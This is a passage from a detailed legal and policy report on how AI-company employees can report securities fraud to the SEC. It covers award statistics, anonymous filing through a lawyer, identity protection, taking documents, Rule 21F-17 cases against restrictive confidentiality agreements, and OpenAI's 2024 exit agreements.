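Many of these actions are follow-ups to earlier cases or penalties for missing paperwork. The SEC counts new cases separately as "standalone" actions, and these also fell, from 303 in 2025 to 235 in 2026. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) notes that the agency disclosed for the first time how many matters it had closed without bringing a case. There were 1,095 in 2025, more than three for every standalone action it filed. So even if a worker's tip leads to an investigation, there is a good chance that the SEC won't bring a case.

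The SEC's leaders explain the lower numbers differently. They say the previous leadership rushed out cases before the presidential inauguration in January 2025 and put too much effort into record-keeping violations in which nobody had been cheated. They want to concentrate on fraud cases, which take longer. This explanation has some merit, and false statements to investors are the kind of fraud they say they want to pursue. But Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026), from a law firm that represents employees, points out that the agency lost 17% of its staff in 2025. Having fewer people makes it harder to bring slower, more difficult cases.

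The choice of defendants also affects awards. *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026), a review by the economic consultancy Brattle, found that only 22% of actions in that period named companies or other organizations without also naming an individual, the lowest share on record. Charging the executive who lied may deter fraud better than fining the company, but it may also leave less money for an award, because an executive seldom has $100 million.

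The total that the SEC obtained in orders has already fallen, from about $2.7 billion in 2025 to $860 million in 2026. These figures exclude one huge judgment in an old Ponzi scheme case and money that defendants had paid in other proceedings. Even if a whistleblower had been behind every 2026 case and the SEC collected every dollar, it could award no more than $258 million.

Awards will take a few years to reflect this, because the SEC is still deciding claims from older cases. Outten & Golden put probable awards still pending at $218 million to $655 million. If an AI company employee sends a tip now, any award will come from a case the SEC brings in 2028 or 2029. WilmerHale says the agency's leaders regard the past year as a starting point and want staff to do more, so the number of cases may recover by then.

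The SEC is also setting up an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics ("super intelligence" is what the federal government now calls AI). WilmerHale expects the office to spot suspicious patterns earlier. That could make some tips about public companies less valuable. It should make little difference to Ruth, because a private company publishes hardly any data for the office to analyze.

### Do awards bring in tips or deter fraud?

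Some of the best-known evidence on whistleblower rewards comes from another law, the False Claims Act, which lets people sue companies that defraud the government and keep a share of the money recovered. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can therefore earn these rewards, compared with 14% in industries where the government was not a major customer.

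Rewards are a plausible reason for this big difference, but hospitals also differ from software companies in other ways. For example, false billing leaves a paper trail that many employees can see, so health care workers might expose more fraud even without a reward.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) addressed this problem by studying changes in incentives under the False Claims Act. Appeals court rulings had made whistleblower lawsuits under the Act more rewarding in some parts of the country than in others. Where the incentives grew stronger, people filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled. If money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen. This is probably the most convincing evidence that rewards work, though it concerns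 fraud against the government rather than against investors.

Only a few researchers have tested the effect of Dodd-Frank itself, which is difficult because the law took effect for every company at once. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies by how much the law increased their exposure to whistleblowers. Some public companies already faced whistleblower lawsuits under state versions of the False Claims Act because state pension funds owned their shares, so Dodd-Frank should have changed less for them. Relative to those companies, the estimated likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the companies with the most new exposure.

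This suggests that the law prevents some fraud as well as helping the SEC catch it. But the estimate assumes that the two groups are alike in other respects, and it relies on a measure of fraud based only on cases someone eventually detected or on possible signs in the accounts. It also can't separate the effect of awards from that of the retaliation protection, because Congress created both at the same time. The companies in the study were all public.

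Whistleblowers also seem to make cases stronger. Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde (2018) found that when a whistleblower was involved, regulators began enforcement proceedings over false financial statements sooner, and the cases ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. However, employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would lead to heavier penalties anyway.

A small reward may discourage some people from reporting. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, asked more than 2,000 people how they would respond to wrongdoing at work under different laws. When people already felt strongly that the conduct was wrong, offering a modest payment could make them less willing to report it, perhaps because the payment made a moral act seem like a badly paid job. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) found no substantial effect of this kind in a later laboratory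 experiment, where rewards made participants more likely to report and mostly left their other motives intact. The first study used hypothetical choices and the second used small stakes, so neither shows how an engineer would behave with her career at risk.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while allegedly misreporting their finances, and that the companies that granted more were less likely to face a whistleblower. An employee with options loses money when the fraud comes out. The finding on stock options may be the most relevant one for AI companies, because options at an AI lab may be worth millions, while an SEC award is unlikely and would take several years. Reporting a large lab could therefore cost an employee more than she could reasonably hope to gain.

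Kohn uses this kind of problem to argue that the SEC should stop giving small awards and denying claims on technicalities, because senior insiders will come forward only for large sums. The Senate committee that wrote the provision had a similar concern and referred to the risk of "career suicide". The argument is persuasive for executives with a lot to lose, but it is less clear that a bigger award would have influenced someone like Kokotajlo, who was ready to give up nearly $2 million and get nothing in return.

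### Whose clients receive the money

Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, got unpublished SEC records through freedom of information requests. In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), Platt argues that the agency has in effect handed much of the work of sorting tips to private lawyers. A disproportionate share of the award money went to clients of a fairly small group of lawyers who bring many cases, including several who used to work at the SEC.

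One explanation is that experienced lawyers turn away weak cases and present the good ones well, so their clients should win more often even if SEC staff treat everyone alike. Another is that an investigator with thousands of unread tips may open the one from a former colleague first. Platt's records can't fully separate these explanations. Either way, a specialist who agrees to take a worker's tip may improve her odds, and if three specialists decline it, that is some evidence that the tip is weak.

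Whistleblowers' lawyers usually take a percentage of the award, so they have little reason to accept a good tip about a start-up that can't pay sanctions. If the SEC relies on these lawyers to screen tips, it may overlook frauds at companies with no money, even when those frauds hurt many people.

### The case against the program

In 2014 Britain's two main financial regulators looked at the American program and advised against copying it. They found no empirical evidence at the time that rewards produced more or better reports, and thought a scheme would be complicated and expensive to run. Later studies have considerably weakened the first objection, but the one about complexity and expense less so. In 2025 SEC staff had to write 198 preliminary summary dispositions, under a shorter procedure used mainly to reject straightforward claims, and 114 full preliminary recommendations to deny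 an award. The awards come from wrongdoers rather than taxpayers, though, and the SEC pays only after it has collected more than three times as much.

They also complain about weak tips. About 27,000 tips arrive in a year, so a good one can easily go unread. Orrick (2026) reports that the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of every kind in 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before, while its staff was shrinking. Rewards must explain some of this volume. But two people account for nearly half of the whistleblower tips, so part of the problem is how to handle those two, and the SEC would need a way to sort tips even if it paid for none of them.

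Secrecy is the most serious of the three complaints. The SEC's award orders usually hide the names of the company, the case and the whistleblower, and sometimes the amount. The law requires the agency to protect whistleblowers' identities, and at a small AI start-up the name of the case could be enough to identify the whistleblower. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the SEC treats similar claims alike, or whether any award has come from a case against an AI company. Platt called the agency's whistleblower report for 2022 the least transparent in its history, and the more recent ones are hardly better. The SEC could publish success rates for different kinds of tipster, and how long claims take, without identifying anyone.

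### The Justice Department's faster, smaller rewards

On October 20, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which is meant to reduce the delay in paying tipsters. It offers $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges, without waiting for a conviction or the payment of a fine. A tipster can still seek a larger reward later if the case brings in a lot of money. EconoTimes' *Trump's Fraud-Tip Reward Claims Clash With Justice Department Rules* (2026) reports that the department generally pays once the charges are unsealed, that every award is discretionary, and that the pilot will run for an initial three years. The published rules do not include the uncapped payment of 1% of the money recovered that President Trump described.

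| | SEC award | New Justice Department reward |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10% to 30% of the money collected | $10,000 to $30,000 |
| What triggers it | A successful case with sanctions above $1 million | Criminal charges |
| Must the government pay a qualifying tipster? | Yes | No |
| Can someone who took part in the fraud qualify? | Sometimes | Not if they actively participated |
| Does it cover lies to investors? | Yes | No |

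Ruth would not qualify for the program in the last row. According to the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), tips must concern health care fraud or fraud on programs and benefits run by certain federal departments. An employee who reports that an AI company billed a government health program for work its software never did might qualify, but one who reports a false slide shown to venture funds would not.

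Baker (2026) argues in *The Joker's Wild* that the new program mostly duplicates existing ones, including the department's own corporate whistleblower program. Since 2024, that program has paid awards only after a forfeiture of more than $1 million. Baker accepts that waiting years for money is hard on whistleblowers. But an early payment of $30,000 would cover about a month of Ruth's lost salary, and she would probably have lost her job long before prosecutors filed any charges.

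## How does anonymous filing through a lawyer work?

A worker can send the SEC a tip anonymously and still collect an award, as long as a lawyer files the tip for her. The SEC learns who she is when she claims the award, which may be years later. The tip doesn't include her name, but her employer may be able to guess who sent it from the facts it contains.

### From the first meeting to the award

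Ruth starts by finding a lawyer to represent her both when she files and when she claims an award. The SEC doesn't require the lawyer to be a specialist. She can't use the company's lawyers, because their client is the company. What Ruth tells an outside lawyer in confidence to get legal advice is normally privileged, even if he doesn't take her case. She should still use her own phone and laptop, because the company may be able to see what she types on its machines.

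She then fills in a paper copy of the SEC's *Form TCR* in her real name. On the current version, she has to describe what happened, explain why she thinks it broke the securities laws, list her evidence, say how and from whom she got it, and say whether she has reported the problem inside the company. The SEC estimates that the form takes an hour and a half to complete, which seems too low.

Ruth signs the form under penalty of perjury. The lawyer checks her passport or driver's license and keeps the signed original in his files.

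The lawyer then has to sign his own certification. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024) requires him to certify that he has verified Ruth's identity and that the information is true and complete as far as he knows. He also certifies that she has irrevocably consented to his giving the SEC the signed original if the agency suspects her of deliberately lying. He would have seven calendar days to hand it over. Ruth shouldn't lose her anonymity over an honest mistake, but she could if she forged an email.

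The lawyer files the tip without Ruth's name, through the SEC's website or by mail or fax. The website is better because the SEC immediately issues a confirmation number for online tips and doesn't acknowledge paper ones. Ruth may need that number to prove that she reported to the SEC before the company fired her.

SEC staff who want to know more contact the lawyer. He can pass their questions on to Ruth, or arrange a call in which she doesn't give her name. If she wants an award, the SEC may require her to explain her information and provide everything else she has on the subject, according to the rules that Hagens Berman reproduces. Helping can also raise her award percentage. In fiscal year 2025, one group of whistleblowers shared about $12 million after meeting SEC investigators many times. Staying anonymous makes such cooperation more awkward, though not impossible.

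If the SEC wins a large enough case and Ruth wants to claim an award, she must put her name on the claim form, Form WB-APP, and the agency must verify her identity before it pays her. If she doesn't claim, she may never have to tell the SEC who she is. Either way, the public doesn't normally learn her identity. In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to a whistleblower who had helped with a case against a company that misled investors about the success of one of its units. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) notes that the order named neither the whistleblower nor the company.

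### Filing without a lawyer

Ruth doesn't need a lawyer to report in her own name. She can also send an anonymous tip without one, but she gives up a lot by doing so.

| How Ruth reports | Can she get an award? | Does Section 21F require the SEC to protect her identity? | Can she sue over retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In her own name, on Form TCR or the SEC's website | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymously, through a lawyer | Yes, once she identifies herself | Yes | Yes, if she can prove the tip was hers |
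| Anonymously, without a lawyer | No | Probably not, though the SEC doesn't have her name | Yes, but proof is harder |
| By email, in her own name | Only if she also files the form in time | Not until she files the form | Yes |

Filing in her own name is simpler for a whistleblower and lets investigators phone her directly, but it puts her name in the SEC's central database of tips. According to an SEC privacy assessment, several of the agency's divisions and offices use that database, though only authorized employees and contractors can see the internal part.

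An anonymous tip filed without a lawyer is hard to fix later. The 30-day limit for filing the proper form applies here too, and resubmitting the information later through a lawyer doesn't solve the problem. The SEC can excuse a late form, but hiring a lawyer starts the 30 days even if Ruth hasn't yet learned about the procedure, and the agency's records would have to show clearly that she otherwise qualified. She would struggle to argue that she didn't know the rule, because the SEC's *Welcome to Tips, Complaints, and Referrals* (2024), the page where people start an online tip, states that a lawyer must complete the form for an anonymous whistleblower.

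### What the SEC must keep secret

Section 21F forbids the SEC from disclosing anything that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity. Besides her name, that could include her job title or a document that only she had. The agency won't release such information in response to a freedom of information request.

The SEC's confidentiality rule, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, has three exceptions. The SEC may disclose identifying information:

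- to a defendant, when the law requires it in a public case that the SEC or another authority has brought
- to certain other authorities, including the Justice Department, state regulators and foreign securities regulators
- as the Privacy Act allows, a federal law on the personal records that agencies hold

American authorities that receive the information must keep it confidential too. Foreign authorities have no such duty under Section 21F, so the SEC decides what assurances to ask them for. This could matter to Ruth if her company has a London office and the SEC asks British regulators for help. According to the law firm BKLW, the SEC's 2026 enforcement manual requires staff to consult the agency's whistleblower office before sharing information that might identify someone.

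The exception for defendants is the most worrying for Ruth, because the defendant would probably be her employer. If the company fights the case, it can demand the evidence against it. The government can usually withhold an informer's name, but the Supreme Court held in *Roviaro v. United States* (1957) that it can't when a fair decision depends on the information. A judge could therefore order the SEC to disclose what it has. If the SEC needs Ruth to testify about her tests, she will almost certainly have to do it under her own name. Most defendants settle, so most tipsters never face disclosure or testimony.

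The 2026 manual gives people under investigation more access to the main evidence before the SEC decides whether to charge them, so a company may now learn some of it earlier. Debevoise's *New SEC Enforcement Cookbook Serves Up A More Transparent Wells Process* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the scope of whistleblower protection is unclear. SEC staff might hold back only what the whistleblower supplied, or anything that could reveal who she is. The statute's wording supports the second, broader reading.

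SEC staff can also reveal a whistleblower's identity by mistake. In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an SEC lawyer investigating Pipeline Trading Systems, which ran a stock-trading platform, had shown one of its executives a notebook from a whistleblower, and that the executive had recognized the handwriting.

### A secret that six people know

Suppose six people at Ruth's company know that the model resisted only 61% of the attacks. The SEC asks the company for those test results and the investor slide. The request doesn't mention a whistleblower, but the company now has six suspects. AI developers have good reason to log who opens which files, because they worry about the theft of their models. If the logs show that only two of the six opened the slide, and one of them is the executive who made it, the company can infer that the other is the whistleblower.

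It doesn't help Ruth much if the company has 3,000 other employees, since they didn't know the number.

Ruth can slightly lower the risk of being identified. In Question 11 of Form TCR, she can list any documents that could reveal her identity and explain why. Her lawyer can ask investigators to request a year of test results from several teams, so that the request doesn't point to one experiment. She can also leave out details that only she knew. But the details that identify a tipster are often the ones that persuade investigators to pursue the tip, so she should probably include them anyway.

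A worker who has already complained internally is even easier to identify. Anthony Menendez, an accountant at the oil services company Halliburton, raised concerns at work about how it recorded revenue, then complained confidentially to the SEC in 2005. When the SEC told Halliburton to preserve documents, the company inferred that he was the source and named him in an email to his colleagues, who began to avoid him. In *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), a federal appeals court held that exposing him was retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley and upheld damages of $30,000. Ruth works at a private company, so she would have to use Section 21F, which provides no damages for being shunned.

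### When employers go looking

The best-known hunt for a whistleblower took place at Barclays, the British bank, after it received anonymous letters in 2016 criticizing its hiring of a friend and former colleague of Jes Staley, the chief executive. The letters went to the bank rather than to the SEC. Staley tried to find out who had written them, and the bank even sought help from the US Postal Service, according to Personnel Today, but the search soon ran out of leads. WealthBriefing reports that New York's financial regulator found Barclays had given out false information during the search.

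In 2018 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Staley £642,430. The FCA said he should have kept his distance from a complaint that was partly about him. The regulators found that he had failed to act with due care but hadn't lacked integrity, and he stayed on as chief executive. They also required Barclays to report to them annually until the end of 2020 on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The New York regulator fined the bank $15 million that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018).

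These were banking regulators, which supervise how a bank handles whistleblowers. AI developers have no equivalent regulator, so the SEC would have to rely on its rule against impeding reports. The eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, which contains the rule, doesn't specifically mention trying to identify someone who has already reported.

The SEC did use that rule against snooping at NS8, the private start-up whose founder Adam Rogas it accused of retaliation. The SEC found that another founder, David Hansen, helped cut off the complaining employee's access to company systems, then used an administrator account to get into the employee's work computer and obtained passwords to the employee's private email and social media accounts. In 2022 Hansen agreed to pay $97,523 without admitting the findings. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented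 because she didn't think the agency had explained how any of this hindered the employee from contacting it. A company that only reads its own access logs would have a stronger argument that it hadn't hindered anyone.

### Taking documents

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives trade secret immunity to employees, contractors and consultants who report suspected violations. It gives Ruth good protection if she confidentially hands her lawyer the slide and her test results to report the fraud. If she later sues over retaliation, she can also use the company's secrets in her case, as long as she files them under seal.

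The immunity covers disclosing secrets, and the act expressly doesn't excuse breaking into files. The immunity also blocks only claims under trade secret law, so a company may try a contract claim instead. A worker may have to prove that she qualifies for the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had carried documents out of the office. He said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the suit at that early stage because it didn't yet know what the documents contained or how he meant to use them. It also ordered him to surrender the documents.

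Courts are much less sympathetic to people who take more than they need. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied almost 11 gigabytes of her employer's files. The federal appeals court that covers California upheld a ruling that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. The court did not decide whether public policy could excuse a whistleblower who took only what she reasonably needed, because Cafasso had copied files too indiscriminately for such an exception to protect her.

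Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the bank BofI, gave documents to federal regulators. The bank brought claims against him for taking them, complaining among other things that he had emailed a file to his mother. In 2017 a federal court in California refused to throw out his defense that public policy protected whistleblowers who take documents to support a report. In 2022, after more than six years of litigation, a jury awarded him $1.5 million on his own claims against the bank.

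Ruth would be wise to take only the slide, a summary of her results, and the email about them. Taking the raw test logs is a bad idea because she was testing whether the model would leak customers' data, and the logs may contain a lot of that data. Taking source code or model weights would prove nothing about the slide and would make her look like a thief.

How she got the email also matters. If someone sent it to her, or it was in a folder she had permission to open, she probably hasn't broken the federal law against hacking, which the Supreme Court read narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). If she guessed the executive's password, she may well have broken it. The SEC won't pay an award for information if a US court determines that the person obtained it by committing a crime.

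A worker often doesn't need to copy the document. On Form TCR, she can describe evidence she doesn't have and say where to find it, and the SEC can then demand it from the company. Not copying the document also avoids adding a suspicious download to the access logs. The company might delete the file first, but destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime for both private and public companies.

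### Paying for a lawyer

Most lawyers who file SEC tips charge a share of any award, often around a third, and nothing if there isn't one. A third of a $900,000 award would be $300,000. Ruth can generally deduct the lawyer's share, so she wouldn't owe federal income tax on it. Before signing, she should check whether she must pay expenses if she gets no award, and whether the agreement covers an appeal. A retaliation lawsuit usually needs a separate agreement.

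This arrangement suits people with strong evidence against a company that can pay. Someone who wants only to report safely, or whose case is unlikely to reach $1 million in sanctions, may have to pay by the hour or look for free help.

Some free help exists specifically for AI workers. Ganz and Koch describe the AI Whistleblower Initiative's services, including a directory of specialist lawyers, many of whom work without charge, and grants toward a whistleblower's defense. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information, which could help someone who isn't sure whether a test result is alarming. But neither legal privilege nor the trade secret immunity would normally cover what an insider tells these experts, because they aren't acting as lawyers or government officials. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law firm,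 also takes clients from technology companies. It filed complaints with the SEC for Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who copied thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021.

Many AI researchers in the United States aren't citizens, and Ganz and Koch warn that losing a job can also mean losing a visa. A worker on an H-1B, a common visa for engineers, generally has at most 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country. A retaliation lawsuit takes far longer, so she should speak to an immigration lawyer before filing anything.

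## Can a confidentiality agreement stop an AI employee from going to the SEC?

No. Under Rule 21F-17, Ruth's company can't enforce, or threaten to enforce, the confidentiality agreement she signed when she joined to keep her from telling the SEC about the slide. The SEC has fined companies merely for asking people to sign agreements with overly broad wording. But the rule protects only what she tells the SEC. The agreement may still stop her from talking to a journalist, and OpenAI's departing staff in 2024 mainly wanted to warn the public.

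### What the rule forbids

Under the rule, as reproduced in the eCFR, nobody may "take any action to impede an individual" from contacting the SEC's staff about a possible breach of the securities laws. This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one.

SEC Rule 21F-17 applies to founders and managers as well as companies, and it protects investors, customers and freelancers as well as employees. It therefore helps some people who can't sue under Section 21F, such as an outside tester who signed a secrecy agreement to get access to a model.

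The rule exempts agreements about information from a lawyer's work for a client, so it would offer little help to the in-house lawyer whom the executive consulted about the slide.

The rule also lets SEC staff talk to an employee or director without asking the company's counsel, if that person contacted the SEC first. Under legal ethics rules, a lawyer often needs that counsel's consent before talking to a company's senior people about a dispute.

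The rule doesn't specifically mention writing a restrictive clause, but the SEC counts that as an "action" too. It first did so in April 2015, against the Houston engineering company KBR. KBR's investigators had witnesses sign a form before being interviewed about staff complaints. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), the form barred witnesses from discussing the interview or its subject without the law department's permission, and warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. KBR had used the form since before the rule existed. The SEC didn't know of anyone the form had kept from contacting the agency, or of any time KBR had enforced it, but it found a violation anyway because the threat of dismissal was itself an obstacle.

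The SEC has a practical reason to treat the clause itself as the violation. When such a clause works, the worker keeps quiet and the SEC never learns that she had anything to report. If the agency could act only after finding a silenced worker, it would mostly find people who had come forward despite the clause.

### Clauses the SEC has penalized

| What the agreement required | Company | Penalty |
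|---|---|---|
| Get the company's permission before discussing an internal investigation | KBR, 2015 | $130,000 |
| Get permission before sharing company information, or pay $75,000 | Brink's, 2022 | $400,000 |
| Give up any whistleblower award | BlueLinx, 2016 | $265,000 |
| Never disparage the company, even to regulators | NeuStar, 2016 | $180,000 |
| Keep a settlement secret and don't approach the SEC about it | J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | $18 million |

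Brink's, which transports cash, is the hardest of these companies to excuse. New employees in the United States had to promise not to share confidential information with any outsider without an executive's written permission. Two days after the KBR order, an outside law firm sent the company's lawyers a memo suggesting an exception for whistleblowers. A week later, the legal department responsible for ordinary staff revised the agreement without adding the exception. It instead added the $75,000 charge for breaking it, plus the company's legal fees. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of The Brink's Company* (2022), Brink's used this version for four years while hiring 2,000 to 3,000 people annually. Midway through that period, lawyers at its headquarters added a whistleblower exception to the severance agreement for executives.

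In 2013, BlueLinx, a distributor of building products, revised its severance agreements to say that departing employees could file a complaint with the SEC but gave up the right to any money from it, including a whistleblower award. About 160 people signed. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016), the agreements also required them to notify the legal department before disclosing confidential information, even when the law compelled them to disclose it. This requirement had no exception for the SEC, so whistleblowers had to identify themselves to the company or risk losing their severance pay.

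NeuStar, a Virginia technology company, banned "any communication that disparages, denigrates, maligns or impugns" the company, explicitly including communication with regulators, according to the SEC's *Company Violated Rule Aimed at Protecting Potential Whistleblowers* (2016). This made it hard to report fraud by the company without breaking the ban. The law firm Constantine Cannon (2017) reports that at least 246 people signed the agreement, and that anyone who broke it could lose all but $100 of their severance pay. The SEC found that the agreement had impeded at least one former employee.

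In the J.P. Morgan case, the brokerage asked customers to sign a secrecy agreement when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) explains that customers could answer the SEC's questions but couldn't contact the agency on their own initiative. Such a clause is easy to mistake for a proper whistleblower exception, so an AI employee should check that her contract lets her contact the SEC without being asked.

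Some companies have made people declare that they haven't complained to the government. D. E. Shaw, a privately owned hedge fund manager, required about 400 departing employees to sign such a statement to receive deferred pay. In 2023 it agreed to pay a $10 million penalty. It had told its staff years earlier that they were free to talk to regulators, but it hadn't corrected the contracts.

A short exception avoids these problems. The one BlueLinx agreed to add lets employees communicate with any government agency, hand over documents without telling the company, and accept an award. A company with such an exception can still protect its secrets from competitors, and can generally ask a departing employee to give up legal claims she already has. If Ruth's company has retaliated against her, she should have a lawyer read any severance agreement before she signs, because she could give up her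 right to sue even though she keeps her right to report.

### Monolith and NS8

The rule also covers private companies, although all the companies in the table were public or belonged to public groups. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska, $225,000 under it. An SEC regional director said in the agency's announcement that "both private and public companies" must follow the rule (SEC 2023).

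Monolith was small, with 236 employees according to *Think Because You Are a Private Company*, a law firm's alert for employers. Whistleblower Network News reports that 22 departing employees signed the agreement. It let them take part in government investigations but denied them "the right to recover money damages" or other relief that an agency awarded, as quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Levies Six Figure Fine Against Private Company*. Monolith broke the rule only because it took away the chance of an award, and the SEC knew of no one who had failed to report because of the agreement. An AI start-up that copied its severance agreement from an old template could easily make the same mistake.

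The case against NS8 co-founder David Hansen didn't involve an agreement. He paid $97,523 for helping to lock a complaining employee out of the company's systems. According to the SEC (2022), Hansen, the start-up's chief information officer, told the chief executive, Adam Rogas, about the employee's concerns before the two of them cut off the employee's access in August 2019. The employee's suspicions about inflated customer numbers were well founded. Rogas later received a five-year prison sentence for defrauding investors of more than $100 million, according to Compliance Week's *All David Hansen articles*.

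In her dissent, *Statement in the Matter of David Hansen*, Commissioner Hester Peirce (2022) argued that cutting off someone's access to data may affect what he can tell the SEC but doesn't stop him from reporting to the agency. The employee had already sent his tip, and the SEC hadn't found that Hansen knew about it. The employee had also threatened to take his allegations to customers and investors, so Hansen may have been trying to protect the company's data. Peirce worried that the SEC's reading would make ordinary security measures legally risky.

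AI developers have strong reasons to restrict access to model weights and customers' data, so they would make the same argument. It is reasonable when a company limits access for everyone, but much weaker when the company locks out one person a day or two after she complains. Peirce's own account of the evidence is also damaging, because it includes Rogas telling Hansen that he had left the employee read-only access to one system "so it looks like an error".

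### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox published the agreements that OpenAI had been giving to departing employees. Signers had to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused to sign could lose the vested equity they had already earned. Other company documents let OpenAI exclude former staff from tender offers, which could leave them with shares they couldn't sell.

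OpenAI's threat was harsher than NeuStar's arrangement. Severance is usually extra money a company offers in return for a signature, but OpenAI was threatening to reclaim pay that people had already earned.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity and released them from their promises not to criticize it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

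The matter then reached the SEC. One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint, and on July 1 their lawyers wrote to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, asking for swift and aggressive enforcement, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had:

- banned disparagement without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
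- required employees to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities
- made them keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements were illegal
- made them give up the payments that Congress created for whistleblowers

If OpenAI's agreements contained these terms, the SEC had a good case. It had already penalized NeuStar for a disparagement ban, KBR for a consent requirement, J.P. Morgan Securities for secret settlements and BlueLinx for making departing employees waive whistleblower awards. Being private wouldn't have protected OpenAI, because the SEC had also penalized Monolith, a private company. Correcting the agreements might have reduced a fine but wouldn't have ruled one out, since KBR paid one even after rewriting its form.

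OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company had made "important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms", according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). Those changes address only the first of the allegations. Wong also said that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, but the D. E. Shaw case shows that such a policy doesn't cure a contract that restricts them.

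On July 22, five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked OpenAI to commit to not enforcing its non-disparagement terms and to remove any others it could use to penalize employees who raised concerns. Stephen Kohn, who represented the whistleblowers, called these requests "not sufficient" and wanted OpenAI to correct what the agreements had already led its staff to believe.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), who had obtained a copy of the July 1 letter, asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and, if so, requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. Finally, he asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities in that time, and whether OpenAI had granted it. This last question would have been awkward to answer, because any requests would show that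 employees thought they needed permission, and a lack of requests might mean the requirement had scared them off.

That August, Altman wrote publicly that in May OpenAI had voided the disparagement terms and its power to cancel vested equity. The company later published its internal policy on raising concerns.

It is harder to find out what the SEC did with the complaint. The agency doesn't normally confirm that it is investigating a company, and it can drop an inquiry without announcing it. Sayidali and colleagues wrote about the affair again in August 2026. They attribute OpenAI's retreat to media coverage, say the law "offered scant protection", and mention no SEC penalty against the company, which is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Under the usual five-year limit on penalties, the SEC has until May 2029 to bring a case over an agreement from May 2024.

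Like OpenAI, Anthropic included promises not to disparage the company in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said that Anthropic had never tied these promises to vested equity, had stopped using them routinely, and wouldn't enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

### Does the SEC punish harmless boilerplate?

Lawyers who advise companies often complain that the SEC applies Rule 21F-17(a) too broadly. Armstrong Teasdale's *Recent SEC Settlement Extends Whistleblower Protection Rule into Data Security* objects that the SEC has applied the rule to routine agreements without proof that anyone felt discouraged from reporting. Bishop's *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* calls the rule "outrageously broad" because it covers "any action" by anyone. After its settlement, KBR stressed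 that it had never stopped anyone from reporting to the SEC.

The complaint is especially similar to a group of cases from September 2024, when the SEC charged seven public companies on the same day, mostly over terms that made workers give up whistleblower awards. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* notes that the SEC didn't find that any of the companies had enforced these terms, or that any employee had kept quiet because of them. The penalties ranged from $19,500 to $1.39 million.

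A 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives some support to the SEC's side. Two House Democrats had asked GAO how these agreements affect people who might report wrongdoing. For the report, *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, GAO interviewed officials at four agencies and specialists at six organizations that advise workers or employers. Most of the specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements can deter people from reporting. This can happen even when a court wouldn't enforce the agreement, because the people who signed it don't know it's unenforceable. Some added that workers fear the cost of a legal fight and may have to pay a lawyer just to find out what an agreement allows.

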